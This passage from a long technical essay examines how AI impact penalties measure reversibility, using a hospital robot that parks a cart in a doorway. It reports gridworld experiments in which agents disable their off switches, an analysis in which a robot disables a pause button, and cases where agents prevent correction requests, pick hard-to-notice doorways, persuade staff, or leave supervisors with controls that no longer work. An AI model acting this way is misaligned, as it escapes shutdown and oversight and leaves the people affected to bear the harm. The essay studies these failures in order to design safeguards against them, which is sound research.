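| Wait, but settle the later decision today | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Wait, and decide once the facts are known | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows. In Fisher and Hanemann's notation,

$$\text{QOV}=\hat V(0)-V^{*}(0)$$

where 0 means no development in the first period, the hat marks a decision-maker who will learn before choosing again, and the star marks one who won't. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2. A council that forgets it will learn something compares 2 with 1 and drains the wetland. One that remembers compares 2 with 3 and waits.

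Acting now can be best even when the quasi-option value is positive. If draining now brought 3 in the first period instead of 1, it would be worth 4 in total and the council should go ahead, although the quasi-option value would still be 2. Fisher and Hanemann trace a dispute in the literature to confusing the value of learning with the net benefit of preservation.

They also distinguish information that arrives whether or not development goes ahead from information that only development can produce, as when an oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. In the second case, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. A hospital may be in a similar position if the designers would not discover that a doorway matters until a robot blocked it and someone complained.

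### The option value of Dixit and Pindyck

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a different measure in their 1994 work on business investment. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value is how much better it is to be able to wait and learn than to make the best now-or-never choice. For the wetland, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 3 − 2 = 1, and it falls to zero if draining now brings the larger early gain. When this value is positive, one should wait.

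Dixit and Pindyck's own example is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 permanently, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. Committing today to build next year at whatever price is worth 545. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) therefore gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 773 − 600 = 173 and a quasi-option value of 773 − 545, or about 227. (Fisher argued in 2000 that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they coincide only in special cases.)

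Both subtractions start from 773, the value to a firm that waits, reads the news correctly and acts on it. Fisher and Hanemann explicitly assume that the second-period choice is "chosen optimally" whatever happens in the first period. Traeger attributes that choice to a "fully sophisticated decision maker". This assumption is often reasonable for a council or firm planning its own next move. But if the later council would drain the wetland whatever it had learned, waiting would be worth only 1, and the chance to learn would add nothing.

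In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) informally states the condition that delay can help only if a better-informed decision or a better moment will follow. He adds that an effect may be reversible because it fades by itself, which usually matters more than active attempts to reverse it. The effect of a parked cart doesn't fade by itself, so somebody has to move the cart.

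Businesses often fail to use their options to abandon projects. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, examine firms that treat research projects as options, paying a little to start a project and expecting to drop it if the results disappoint. They argue that the flexibility comes from dropping the project, which firms find hard because a failed trial never proves that a project can't succeed. The team can ask for more time or try another market. Its managers also have different incentives from the executives who approved the project, so the two groups disagree about when to stop. Setting deadlines and criteria in advance makes a firm more likely to quit, but the firm may then waste promising discoveries the team made along the way.

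### How likely the undo has to be

The doorway shows how much the assumption of good use can hide. Suppose that blocking it gains 1, by shortening the robot's route. With probability 0.5, staff later need the doorway, and they lose 10 if it stays blocked. Clearing it costs 1. Let p be the probability that the holder of the undo decision, whoever that is, clears the doorway when staff need it, and suppose the holder otherwise leaves it alone. The expected result for everyone together is

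$$1-0.5\,\big[\,p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 10\,\big]=-4+4.5p$$

Leaving the doorway clear is worth 0, so blocking it pays only if p is greater than 8/9, or about 89%.

| Probability of clearing when needed | Expected result of blocking |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 8/9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

If the holder will never move the cart (p = 0), parking it there has the same value as welding the door shut. A best-case measure sets p = 1, so the blockage scores 0.5 regardless of what the holder will do.

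The ability to clear the doorway is worth 4.5 to a perfect holder, since it raises the result from −4 to 0.5. Of this, 4 comes from having the choice at all, because a holder who had to decide in advance would clear the doorway every time, for a result of 0. The other 0.5 is the quasi-option value, which comes from knowing whether staff need the doorway. A holder who acts with probability p gets only 4.5p.

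The threshold varies from case to case. If the blockage gains g, staff need the doorway with probability q, the loss is L and clearing costs c, then blocking pays only if

$$p>\frac{qL-g}{q\,(L-c)}$$

as long as clearing costs less than the loss it prevents. With a loss of 3 instead of 10, the threshold is 50%. With a loss of 100, it is about 99%. As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches certainty, so best-case reasoning is least reliable for the changes that could do the most harm. It does much better for the widget factory, where waiting is cheap. If a firm that waited sometimes ignored the news and built anyway, waiting would still beat building now as long as it used the news more than about 24% of the time.

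The robot's reward doesn't include other people's losses. It gains 1 from blocking the doorway with the cart and would lose 1 by clearing it, even though clearing it would spare other people a loss of 10. If the robot decides whether to clear the doorway and nothing else in its reward changes that incentive, the probability p that the doorway is cleared is 0, but p may be high if a porter decides. The physical facts about the cart are the same in both cases, so the designers would have to estimate p by studying whoever makes the decision.

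### When the need and the failure come together

The relevant p is the probability that the holder acts when the undo is needed, which may be much lower than its average over all occasions. Suppose porters clear blocked doorways 95% of the time on ordinary days, but staff need this doorway during evacuations, when porters are busy and clear it only 40% of the time. The expected result is therefore −2.2, whereas using the 95% figure would give a small gain of about 0.28.

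The same problem arises in a dispute within *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a leading moral priority. Some longtermists don't know whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad. One argument for preventing extinction anyway is that it keeps the choice open, since extinction can't be undone. Our descendants will know more about ethics and the world, and if they conclude that humanity shouldn't spread into space, or even that it shouldn't continue, they can act on that.

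*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the worst futures are the ones in which nobody would use the option. If people in a dystopia could reflect carefully, coordinate and act for the good of all, it would be hard to explain how their world had become so dystopian. The post quotes earlier versions of this argument. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about space than people could make today. Lukas Gloor writes that leaving the matter to wise descendants ensures good decisions "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if space settlement starts before people have finished reflecting, the distances between civilisations may prevent them from coordinating on anything.

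Gloor still thinks the option has some value. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long reflection, and wise descendants could reduce it. They might also discover considerations that change which risks look worst. He concludes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", but can't make it the top priority for someone who gives only a small chance to the moral views on which humanity's survival is very valuable. The post recommends spending some effort on improving the future that humanity would survive into, and doesn't recommend raising the risk of extinction.

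One commenter asked for a narrower title, since the objection is to an argument about extinction and readers might take it as a case against keeping options open in general. Another thought the post was too optimistic about futures under human control, because many people hold values he finds horrifying and would keep them after reflection. He found the argument for keeping options open strongest when the options were his own, but even then he thought he might lose his ideals before he had to choose.

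The objection seems right, though limited. It shows that p, the probability of good use, is probably lowest where the stakes are highest, so multiplying the average p by the average benefit would overstate the option's value. It doesn't show that p is low across all futures, which nobody can measure.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have debated the same gap between what someone could do and what they will do. In the best-known example, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He is able to do both, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. That is the worst outcome, because nobody else will review the book in time. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review. The question is whether he should accept.

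*Possibilists* say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists* say he should not, because of what will happen if he does. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, defend evaluating options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them" (quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009). Reachability and attainable utility are possibilist measures, because they score the parked cart by the best course of action the robot could take next, whereas policy-dependent reversibility scores it by what the robot will do.

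The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the main arguments, including two objections to possibilism. The first is that a person who follows the possibilist's advice can bring about the worst outcome, however terrible it is. The second appeals to prudence, since someone who is afraid of flying and will certainly refuse to board seems foolish to buy a plane ticket merely because she could board.

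Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape their duties by having bad characters. It excuses the professor from helping because he is lazy. Similarly, if a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill the one, even though he could easily kill nobody. Possibilists can also explain why it seems right for the professor to decline. They say he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if he won't write it.

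Jackson and Pargetter, as quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), hold that the professor ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they deny that this prevents him from doing as he ought. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after saying yes, so it would no longer be true that he ought to say no. *Probabilism* proposes another solution, designed for agents whose future choices are still open. The holder's later choice is also open in the doorway calculation, which assigns it a probability.

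The most useful part of the debate for impact penalties concerns an adviser. Suppose the professor asks a friend what to do, and the friend knows the professor won't write the review. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson agree that the friend should tell him to decline. The friend can't control the professor's laziness, so declining is the best result the friend can achieve. Feldman compares the friend to someone directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, that person shouldn't tell him to turn right.

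A designer who chooses an impact penalty is in the friend's position. The designer wants to steer the robot away from acts that will turn out badly and, at least once training has finished, has to predict what the robot will do later. Both camps then support scoring the parked cart by what the robot will do. One can still hold that a robot which could clear the doorway ought to clear it, but this obligation doesn't change whether it will.

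The case for counting a future action is stronger when the agent can settle it now. *Securitists*, who take a position between the two camps, hold that a person should treat future acts they can't secure today like the acts of somebody else. If the robot can schedule a return trip that it will certainly make, undoing is a real option when it parks. But if it recalculates its best route at every step and will choose tomorrow to drive on, planning today to come back does not secure the return trip.

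The murderer's case warns against relying on predictions everywhere, though. Suppose a penalty compares blocking one doorway with what the robot would otherwise do, and the robot would otherwise block ten. Blocking one then looks like an improvement. The prediction should therefore cover what follows from the robot's act, and the baseline shouldn't give the robot credit for holding back from something worse. (An agent that can restrict its own choices could exploit such credit deliberately.)

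### Future tasks and objectives revealed later

The best defence of best-case measures is that the option belongs to people rather than to the robot. They may later give the robot a new goal, as in the repeated game in *Conservative Agency*, and it will then follow the best policy for that goal.

Krakovna and colleagues built their 2020 method on this idea. They assume that an unknown second task will follow the present one in the same environment, starting from whatever state the agent has left behind. While working, the agent simulates future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. It receives an extra reward

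$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^{*}(s)$$

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V*_i(s) measures how quickly the best policy for that task would reach its goal from state s. D(s) is the chance that the current task ends now, and β sets how much future tasks count. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the future-task reward becomes a reward for reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues instead spread F evenly over all states, so a robot that breaks a vase loses its reward for every future task that needs the vase.

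This simple version brings back interference, since the customer who eats the sushi also makes some future tasks impossible. They therefore add a hypothetical reference agent that has been doing nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the credit in an environment without chance is

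$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

After the customer has eaten the dish, the reference agent cannot reach a state where it is uneaten, so the real agent gains nothing by grabbing it. For a future task that needs a clear doorway, the reference agent is already at the goal, while the robot beside its parked cart is three moves away. The credit falls from 1 to about 0.97, which is again a small loss.

When every future task's value was computed exactly, agents that used the reference agent avoided both interference and side effects on the four boards small enough for this computation. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network was less reliable. On the largest board, with three boxes and three coins, it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for agents that had either no extra reward or a reward for reversibility.

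*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the fuller theory, using a game in which a person knows the true reward function and the agent doesn't. At a random time, the person reveals the whole function in one message. Until then, the agent should balance the reward it expects on average against its ability to pursue whichever objective it is later given. The paper compares the agent to an Uber driver with no passenger, who does well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

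If the message has the same probability ρ of arriving at every step, the agent's best behaviour before it arrives is to maximise

$$R'(s)=(1-\rho)\,\bar R(s)+\rho\;\mathbb E_{R}\big[V_R^{*}(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − ρ)γ. The first term contains the average reward over all the objectives the person might have. The second contains the attainable utility for each of them, averaged in the same way. The maximum over policies inside V* is legitimate here, because after the message the agent switches to the best policy for the true reward.

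The formula also makes the value of keeping options open depend on whether anyone will ask the agent to change course. As ρ approaches 0, the second term vanishes, so the ability to change course has no value. Turner and colleagues note that if the expected wait for correction grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward.

In the parked cart example, the real loss can quickly exceed the penalty. Suppose again that a clear doorway is worth 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, and that the robot stays three moves from clearing it. At each step, the designers notice and correct the robot with probability ρ. Their correction either works or has no effect, in which case the cart stays for good. The average losses are as follows.

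| Average wait for correction | Loss if the robot always complies | Loss if it complies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2.97 | 51.5 |
| 10 steps | 11.9 | 55.9 |
| 100 steps | 51.7 | 75.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 91.3 | 95.6 |

The drop in attainable utility is 2.97 in every case. It predicts the real loss only when correction is immediate and the robot obeys.

Turner and colleagues tested the formalism on two boards from *Conservative Agency*, one with a crate and one with a pacing person. They trained agents with and without AUP, then scored each as if someone had revealed a new objective at step 10. With random objectives, AUP scored higher in 78% of cases on the crate board but only 49% on the person board, a difference they couldn't explain. AUP won by 472 and 495 points when the hidden objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, and lost by only 2 and 20 when it was the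 exact opposite. An agent that does nearly as well on an objective as on its reverse gives designers a lot of room for error.

However, the scores don't show how a trained agent would respond to a correction, because Turner and colleagues assumed it would comply. For everything after step 10, they used the value of the best possible policy for the new objective. This fits the theory, in which the agent can follow an optimal policy as soon as it learns the true reward.

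Besides compliance, the game assumes that the agent can't affect when the message arrives. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or may wander too far away for them to reach it easily. Trying to stay able to pursue many objectives can make this worse, because it gives the agent a reason to gain power. AUP penalises such gains, but Turner and colleagues haven't derived AUP, or any other existing penalty, as a solution to their game.

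For the hospital, p is now the product of three probabilities: that someone notices the blocked doorway in time, that they can then reach and redirect the robot, and that it obeys. If each is 95%, p is about 86%, which is below the threshold of 89%, so blocking the doorway loses a little on average even though each step usually works. The designers can improve the first two by watching more closely and keeping the robot within reach. To improve the third, they need an agent that will do as they ask, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a formula for the desired motivation is not enough to know how to train a system to have it.

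## Defining effective reversibility when the agent holds the undo decision

Whether anyone clears a blocked doorway depends on who notices it, who decides what to do and how the robot then behaves. The degree of reversibility φ leaves all of this out because it assumes the best available policy. Policy-dependent reversibility includes the robot's real behaviour, but it counts every return to the old state, even one that nobody wants. The definition of *effective reversibility* below adds the missing conditions. It is a new combination of ideas from the literature.

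### The parts of the definition

Suppose the robot has parked its cart in the doorway. To predict whether the doorway will be usable when staff need it, we have to replace the best policy with the policies actually followed by the agent (π_A) and by the *holder of the undo decision* (π_H). The holder is whoever decides whether to reverse the change, which may be the robot, a porter or the hospital's facilities department.

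People rarely need or want the old state back exactly, so we also need a measure D of how far the present state differs from it in ways that matter to the people affected, and a tolerance ε for that difference.

Reversal also has to come in time and at a bearable price. The deadline of K steps runs from the moment T when the need arises, since an evacuation doesn't wait for someone to file a report. The cost C includes everyone's costs, up to a budget B. Together these give

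$$E(s,a)=\Pr\Big(\exists\,k\le K:\ D(s_{T+k},s)\le\varepsilon,\ C_{T+k}\le B\ \Big|\ s,\ a,\ \text{reversal called for at }T;\ \pi_A,\pi_H\Big)$$

When reversal is called for, E is the probability that the earlier state is restored closely enough, by the deadline and within the budget, given how the holder and the agent will actually act.

The older definitions are special cases of E. If the tolerance is zero, the deadline and budget are unlimited, and reversal is always called for immediately, E becomes policy-dependent reversibility. If we also replace the real policies with the best one for getting back, E becomes φ. In the doorway example, p was a value of E, and it had to exceed 8/9 for blocking the doorway to be worthwhile.

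### Why only needed reversals count

A penalty that rewarded every return to the old state would encourage the agent to undo its own task. A robot that delivers lunch trays could score perfectly on policy-dependent reversibility by taking each tray back to the kitchen before the patient had eaten, which is another case of offsetting. With E, what the robot does with the tray matters only when somebody needs it taken back, for instance because it went to a patient with an allergy.

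In this definition, a reversal is "called for" if the people affected would want it if they knew the facts, whether or not anyone asks for it. Suppose carts block doorways that staff need on 100 occasions. Staff report 60 of them, and the robot clears 57 in time. It has met 95% of requests, but E is 57%. A hospital that measured only requests would overestimate the robot's effective reversibility, and the measured figure could rise further if staff stopped reporting the difficult cases.

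Basing E on needs makes it harder to measure, because someone has to look for blocked doorways that nobody reported. It also requires a judgement about what people want, as D does. Armstrong's bucket of water example suggests that no useful definition can avoid such judgements completely.

### One cart, three ways to divide the work

In the original example, E is zero if the robot both decides and acts, however urgently staff need to get through. Better motors or a stronger hitch would raise φ on days when the cart jams, but they wouldn't change E.

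If a person decides and the robot acts, every step in a sequence has to succeed. Suppose staff notice the cart in time on 80% of the occasions when they need the doorway. If the earlier steps succeed, staff can get an order to the robot 95% of the time, it obeys 98% of the time, it is near enough to arrive before the deadline 90% of the time, and the cart comes loose 90% of the time. E is the product of these rates, about 60%. φ is 90%, because the best policy could prevent every failure except the jammed cart.

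If a porter both decides whether to move the cart and moves it, the robot's abilities hardly matter. If the robot's hitch broke, φ would be zero under every policy the robot has, but a porter could still push the cart away in seconds. Measures based on the robot's abilities would then overstate the harm. They would understate it if the robot could release the cart's wheel lock and the porter couldn't.

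A person who is supposed to reverse a change needs:

- **Notice.** They have to find out about the change, and that it is causing a problem, before the deadline.
- **Authority.** A porter who may not touch robotic equipment has to find someone who may.
- **Skill.** They need to know how to release the wheel lock, or which command the robot will accept.
- **Time.** They may be free on an ordinary afternoon and fully occupied during an evacuation.
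- **No interference.** The robot mustn't hide the cart, refuse the order or park another cart in the same place five minutes later.

*Human Control* (2023) formalises part of this list for the case of shutting an agent down. It requires vigilance from the human, and obedience and caution from the agent. Only obedience can be defined without reference to human values, although the agent has to understand what shutdown is. The definitions of vigilance and caution include the person's true utility function. The paper finds that this arrangement, in which people can give effective instructions, preserves their autonomy better than one that needs less human oversight.

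A supervisor can also keep its authority and a working control after they have stopped having any effect. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe a group of AI agents that runs deliveries. At first every dispatch needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Later, some agents keep copies of old routes, and others learn to repair broken communication links. When the supervisor closes a region again, vehicles keep arriving, though every agent is acting within its role. Han and Boyle call the restriction "operable but ineffective".

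Their remedy is to set up and test a replacement control before the old one stops working. One example is a gate that blocks any dispatch without a current authorisation for its region. They define a group as reversible as long as some authorised intervention can keep a specified harm rare while preserving a required level of service. This definition concerns a group's ability to cause an effect, whereas E concerns a change already made, but both depend on whether an intervention would work against agents that adapt.

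Han and Boyle also distinguish *effective* control from *justified* control. A gate may stop every vehicle, but if the records omit a delegation of authority that could bypass it, the supervisor has no grounds for relying on it. Similarly, a hospital may have a high value of E but no good evidence for it. Han and Boyle's paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often controls fail in this way or what it costs to replace them in time.

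### What the off-switch experiments found

People can stop an agent from making things worse by switching it off, and two sets of experiments tested whether impact penalties preserve that ability. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues included a board on which the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch within two steps. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the task unfinished. Krakovna and colleagues later used the same board.

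| Penalty and baseline | Switch left alone in Turner and colleagues' test | Switch left alone in Krakovna and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, all changes, stepwise inaction | yes | not tested |
| AUP, all changes, inaction | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only, stepwise inaction | no | not tested |
| AUP, losses only, inaction | not tested | no |
| Relative reachability, losses only, inaction | no | no |
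| Relative reachability, all changes, inaction | not tested | yes |
| AUP, all changes, starting state | no | yes |

The penalties on losses failed wherever either group tested them with an inaction baseline. Preserving the agent's abilities doesn't necessarily preserve people's abilities. An agent that disables its off switch can still do everything it could do before, and for longer. None of its abilities decreases, so it incurs no penalty for disabling the switch, even though people can no longer stop it.

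Counting gains as well as losses helped because shutdown would have reduced the agent's attainable utility to nothing, which makes avoiding shutdown a large gain. But the penalty has to be calculated far enough ahead to include that gain. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable utility of 250, and doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the best policy would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and being switched off is about 250. Their planning agents avoided this error by simulating inaction up to the ninth step, by which time the shutdown had happened. A version that learned without a model couldn't run these simulations,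 and it disabled the switch.

The two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues report that the agent left the switch alone only when the penalty's weight was above 1, but they ran the comparison at 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty, which may account for the difference. They also note that the difference between counting losses and counting all changes disappeared on another off-switch board, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

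Even the successful penalties contain no term for people's access to the switch. They work on this board because shutdown is about to happen. If people were going to press the switch at step 50 and the agent disabled it at step 5, a simulation that stopped a few steps later would show the agent still running whether or not it had disabled the switch. The difference in attainable utility, and therefore the penalty, would be close to zero.

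### Penalties based on what other people can do

A more direct approach is to base the penalty on other people's prospects. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add to the agent's reward the returns that others can expect after it has finished:

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

The second term applies only when the agent reaches a final state s′. Each V is a possible value function for somebody else, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's. Unlike the values in attainable utility preservation, V can belong to someone whose abilities differ from the agent's, and it needn't be based on optimal behavior.

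One of their gridworlds contains a factory with a single key. An agent has to fetch the key, wood and a hammer, build a box and leave, and a second agent wants to do the same. With α₂ = 0, the first agent walks out with the key. In a version where both agents act at the same time and the second follows a fixed policy, the rewards were:

| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | First agent | Second agent | What the first agent does |
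|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | leaves with the key |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | returns the key on its way out |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | lets the other agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so a weight just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. It does so because somebody needs the key. It has no such reason to dismantle its box, so the reward doesn't lead to the offsetting that a reward for every return would.

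The same calculation works for the cart. If clearing the doorway means a loss of 1 for the robot but prevents a loss of 10 for staff when they need it, the robot will clear it at that point once it gives their losses more than a tenth of the weight of its own. The robot will clear it immediately, when there is only a 50% chance that anyone will need it, only if that weight is more than a fifth.

The hard part is obtaining V, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to learn a realistic distribution over other people's value functions. They also point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Their main formulation assumes that people act one after another, which roughly fits a household robot working while the residents are out, but not a hospital. Because the extra term applies only at the end, an agent whose effects on others are bad may gain by never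 finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish.

Large weights have drawbacks too. In another of their examples, an agent that gave a large weight to a garden's owner spent 50 points building a fence that forced a third agent to take a longer route.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid having to know what people want by counting the goals they could achieve. With the paper's usual setting, the power of person h is

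$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^2$$

V_h(s,g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g, given the robot's actual policy and a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes. Someone who can choose between two outcomes, and is guaranteed to get the one they choose, has one bit of power.

Suppose a nurse can always use the ward she is in, but can use the ward beyond the doorway only if the robot clears the doorway when she asks, which it does with probability p. Her power is log₂(1 + p²). It is 1 bit if the robot always clears the doorway, 0.32 bits if it does so half the time, and 0 if it never does. A measure based on the best available policy would give 1 bit in every case.

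In a small test with one person and one robot, the person couldn't open a locked door, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. Moving out of the way is close to what the parked cart case requires, although five runs on one tiny board can't show how the method would work in a hospital.

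A robot with this objective also has reason to ask before doing anything irreversible, because obeying at once ends the person's chance to change their mind. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give an example where people choose wrongly 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. By their formula, asking for confirmation once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly.

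The results for off switches are less reassuring. In the 2026 analysis, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it. Destruction would permanently remove the robot's help, which is a loss of human power under the formula. If that help is valuable enough, or people are likely enough to press the pause button, the robot disables the pause button too. A robot whose objective is built entirely from human options can thus take away people's option to get rid of it, which they may need most if its model of their interests is wrong.

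### When training changes the penalty

Unlike an ordinary reward, a penalty based on E does not have a fixed value for each state and action, because E depends on what the agent will do later, and training changes that behavior.

In the earlier doorway example, staff had a 50% chance of losing 10 if nobody cleared the cart. Suppose that when the robot parks, the designers penalize it by the staff's expected loss, 5(1 − E).

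| Plan | Gain from parking | Penalty | Expected cost of clearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doorway clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park, and clear when needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Park, and never clear | 1 | 5 | 0 | −4 |

Parking and clearing when needed is the best plan, but the robot has no reason to stick to it. Once the cart is in the doorway, the penalty is already settled, and clearing would only reduce the robot's reward by 1.

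One response is to calculate E from the policy the robot had in the previous round of training. Suppose it used to clear every doorway that staff needed. The estimate of E is then 1, so parking incurs no penalty. Nothing the robot does in this round affects the estimate, so it keeps parking and stops clearing. The designers then measure E as 0 and raise the penalty to 5, and the robot stops parking and settles at a total of 0. The lagged estimate eventually prevents the harm, after a round of blocked doorways, but it never gives the robot a reason to clear one.

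Performative reinforcement learning studies this kind of loop, in which deploying a policy changes the rewards or the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy if the changes are smooth and the training objective includes a suitable regularising term. A stable policy may still perform poorly. In a simulation with five states and four actions, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from a policy that chose every action with equal probability. Repeated retraining never changed that policy because it was already stable, but an algorithm that accounted for the policy's effect on the environment found better ones.

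Heitzig and Potham (2025) face the same problem, since human power in their formula depends on the robot's policy and the policy depends on human power. They show that the equations have a single solution if the environment can never return to an earlier state. Otherwise there may be several solutions, and learning may fail to converge. A theory of reversibility is about environments that can return to earlier states, so the guarantee of a single solution doesn't cover them. Heitzig and Potham make the robot's choices change gradually with its estimates to stop small errors from spreading. Their robot can also make binding commitments. A promise to clear the doorway on request would make the 0.5 plan available, as long as something outside the robot enforced it.

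Designers can also fix the undo policy in advance. They train a separate recovery policy, freeze it and calculate E on the assumption that it takes over whenever staff need the doorway. Since training no longer changes that policy, the penalty is an ordinary reward again. It also discourages the robot from leaving carts where the recovery policy can't reach them. But the assumption has to be true. If the robot decides when to hand over control, it will never use the recovery policy. The frozen policy also needs retesting when the building or the equipment changes.

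Giving the decision to an outside holder, such as a porter, removes the robot's later choice from the calculation. The designers can then estimate E by watching porters. But if the robot clears most doorways itself, porters may stop checking, and E will fall without any change in the robot. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this slower kind of feedback with an environment that depends on both its previous form and the current policy. An outside holder is still easier to deal with than a robot judging itself, because porters don't get a reward for leaving carts where they are.

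The designers could also drop the forecast and penalize the robot by 10 whenever it leaves a request unanswered past the deadline. As long as the state includes a record of requests, this is a fixed reward, and it gives the right incentive at the right moment, since clearing lowers the robot's reward by 1 but avoids the penalty of 10. However, the robot now gets more reward when fewer requests arrive.

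### Preventing the request

Suppose the robot answers every request and can park a cart in either of two doorways. When staff need a doorway, they notice that it is blocked 90% of the time if it is the main one, but only 10% of the time if it is the back one. The robot's expected penalty from answering requests is 0.45 for the main doorway and 0.05 for the back one. It therefore chooses the back doorway, which raises the staff's expected loss from unnoticed carts from 0.5 to 4.5. Training will favour whichever places produce fewer requests, even if the robot has no plan to deceive anyone.

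If E is conditional on need, it falls from 90% to 10% when the robot changes doorways, so the definition captures the harm. A measure conditional on requests would stay at 100%. In practice, this benefit requires someone to check for blocked doorways without relying on the robot's reports. Han and Boyle similarly say that restricted agents' own records of who holds authority aren't sufficient evidence.

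Persuasion is harder to handle because it can change the need. A robot might convince staff that the back doorway is no longer in use, or accustom them to a detour until they stop minding. If the doorway really is out of use, telling them so is helpful. Need therefore has to be defined by what people would want with accurate information and without pressure from the agent, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that. The problem remains when the agent's effect is measured in terms of human power. Heitzig and Potham say their robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when this would help them coordinate, and suggest an extra penalty to discourage it.

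Some designs try to remove the motive. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes earlier work that adjusted an agent's utility so that it was indifferent to being switched off. For the hospital robot, this would mean adding a reward of 1 for each request it answers, to offset the utility it loses by answering. The robot would then have no reason to prefer or avoid the back doorway. If the reward were slightly too high, it would gain by creating blockages and clearing them.

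*The Off-Switch Game* instead proposes an agent that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong. A robot unsure whether staff mind the cart can treat a request as information about its real objective, so it has a reason not to block it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes when this fails. The agent may be too confident in its estimate, or people may be too irrational for their instructions to be informative. If the agent has another way to get the same information, it may also prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

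*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five terms in strict order of priority: deference to commands, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, a limit on irreversible impact that resembles AUP, and the ordinary task. The first three correspond to what a person needs to reverse a change. Truthfulness helps them learn of it, access to the switch keeps their authority usable, and deference means the agent won't resist. The AUP-like term covers only whether the change can still be reversed once those needs are met.

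### An agent that may ask but not decide

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes the undo decision away from the acting agent, a language model working through a long task. The system saves a checkpoint before each action. If the agent detects a possible mistake, it can request a rollback through a tool that accepts only a written reason and changes nothing by itself. A reviewer then decides whether to continue or go back, and a separate step chooses the checkpoint. The reviewer also inspects the work on a schedule, and sooner if the last review found signs of trouble, so it can order a rollback the agent never requested.

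The reviewer's instructions offer some protection against persuasion. The reviewer must treat only the actions the agent carried out and the resulting observations as evidence about the environment, not the agent's reasoning about what it has done or found.

Yu and colleagues compared different triggers for review on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

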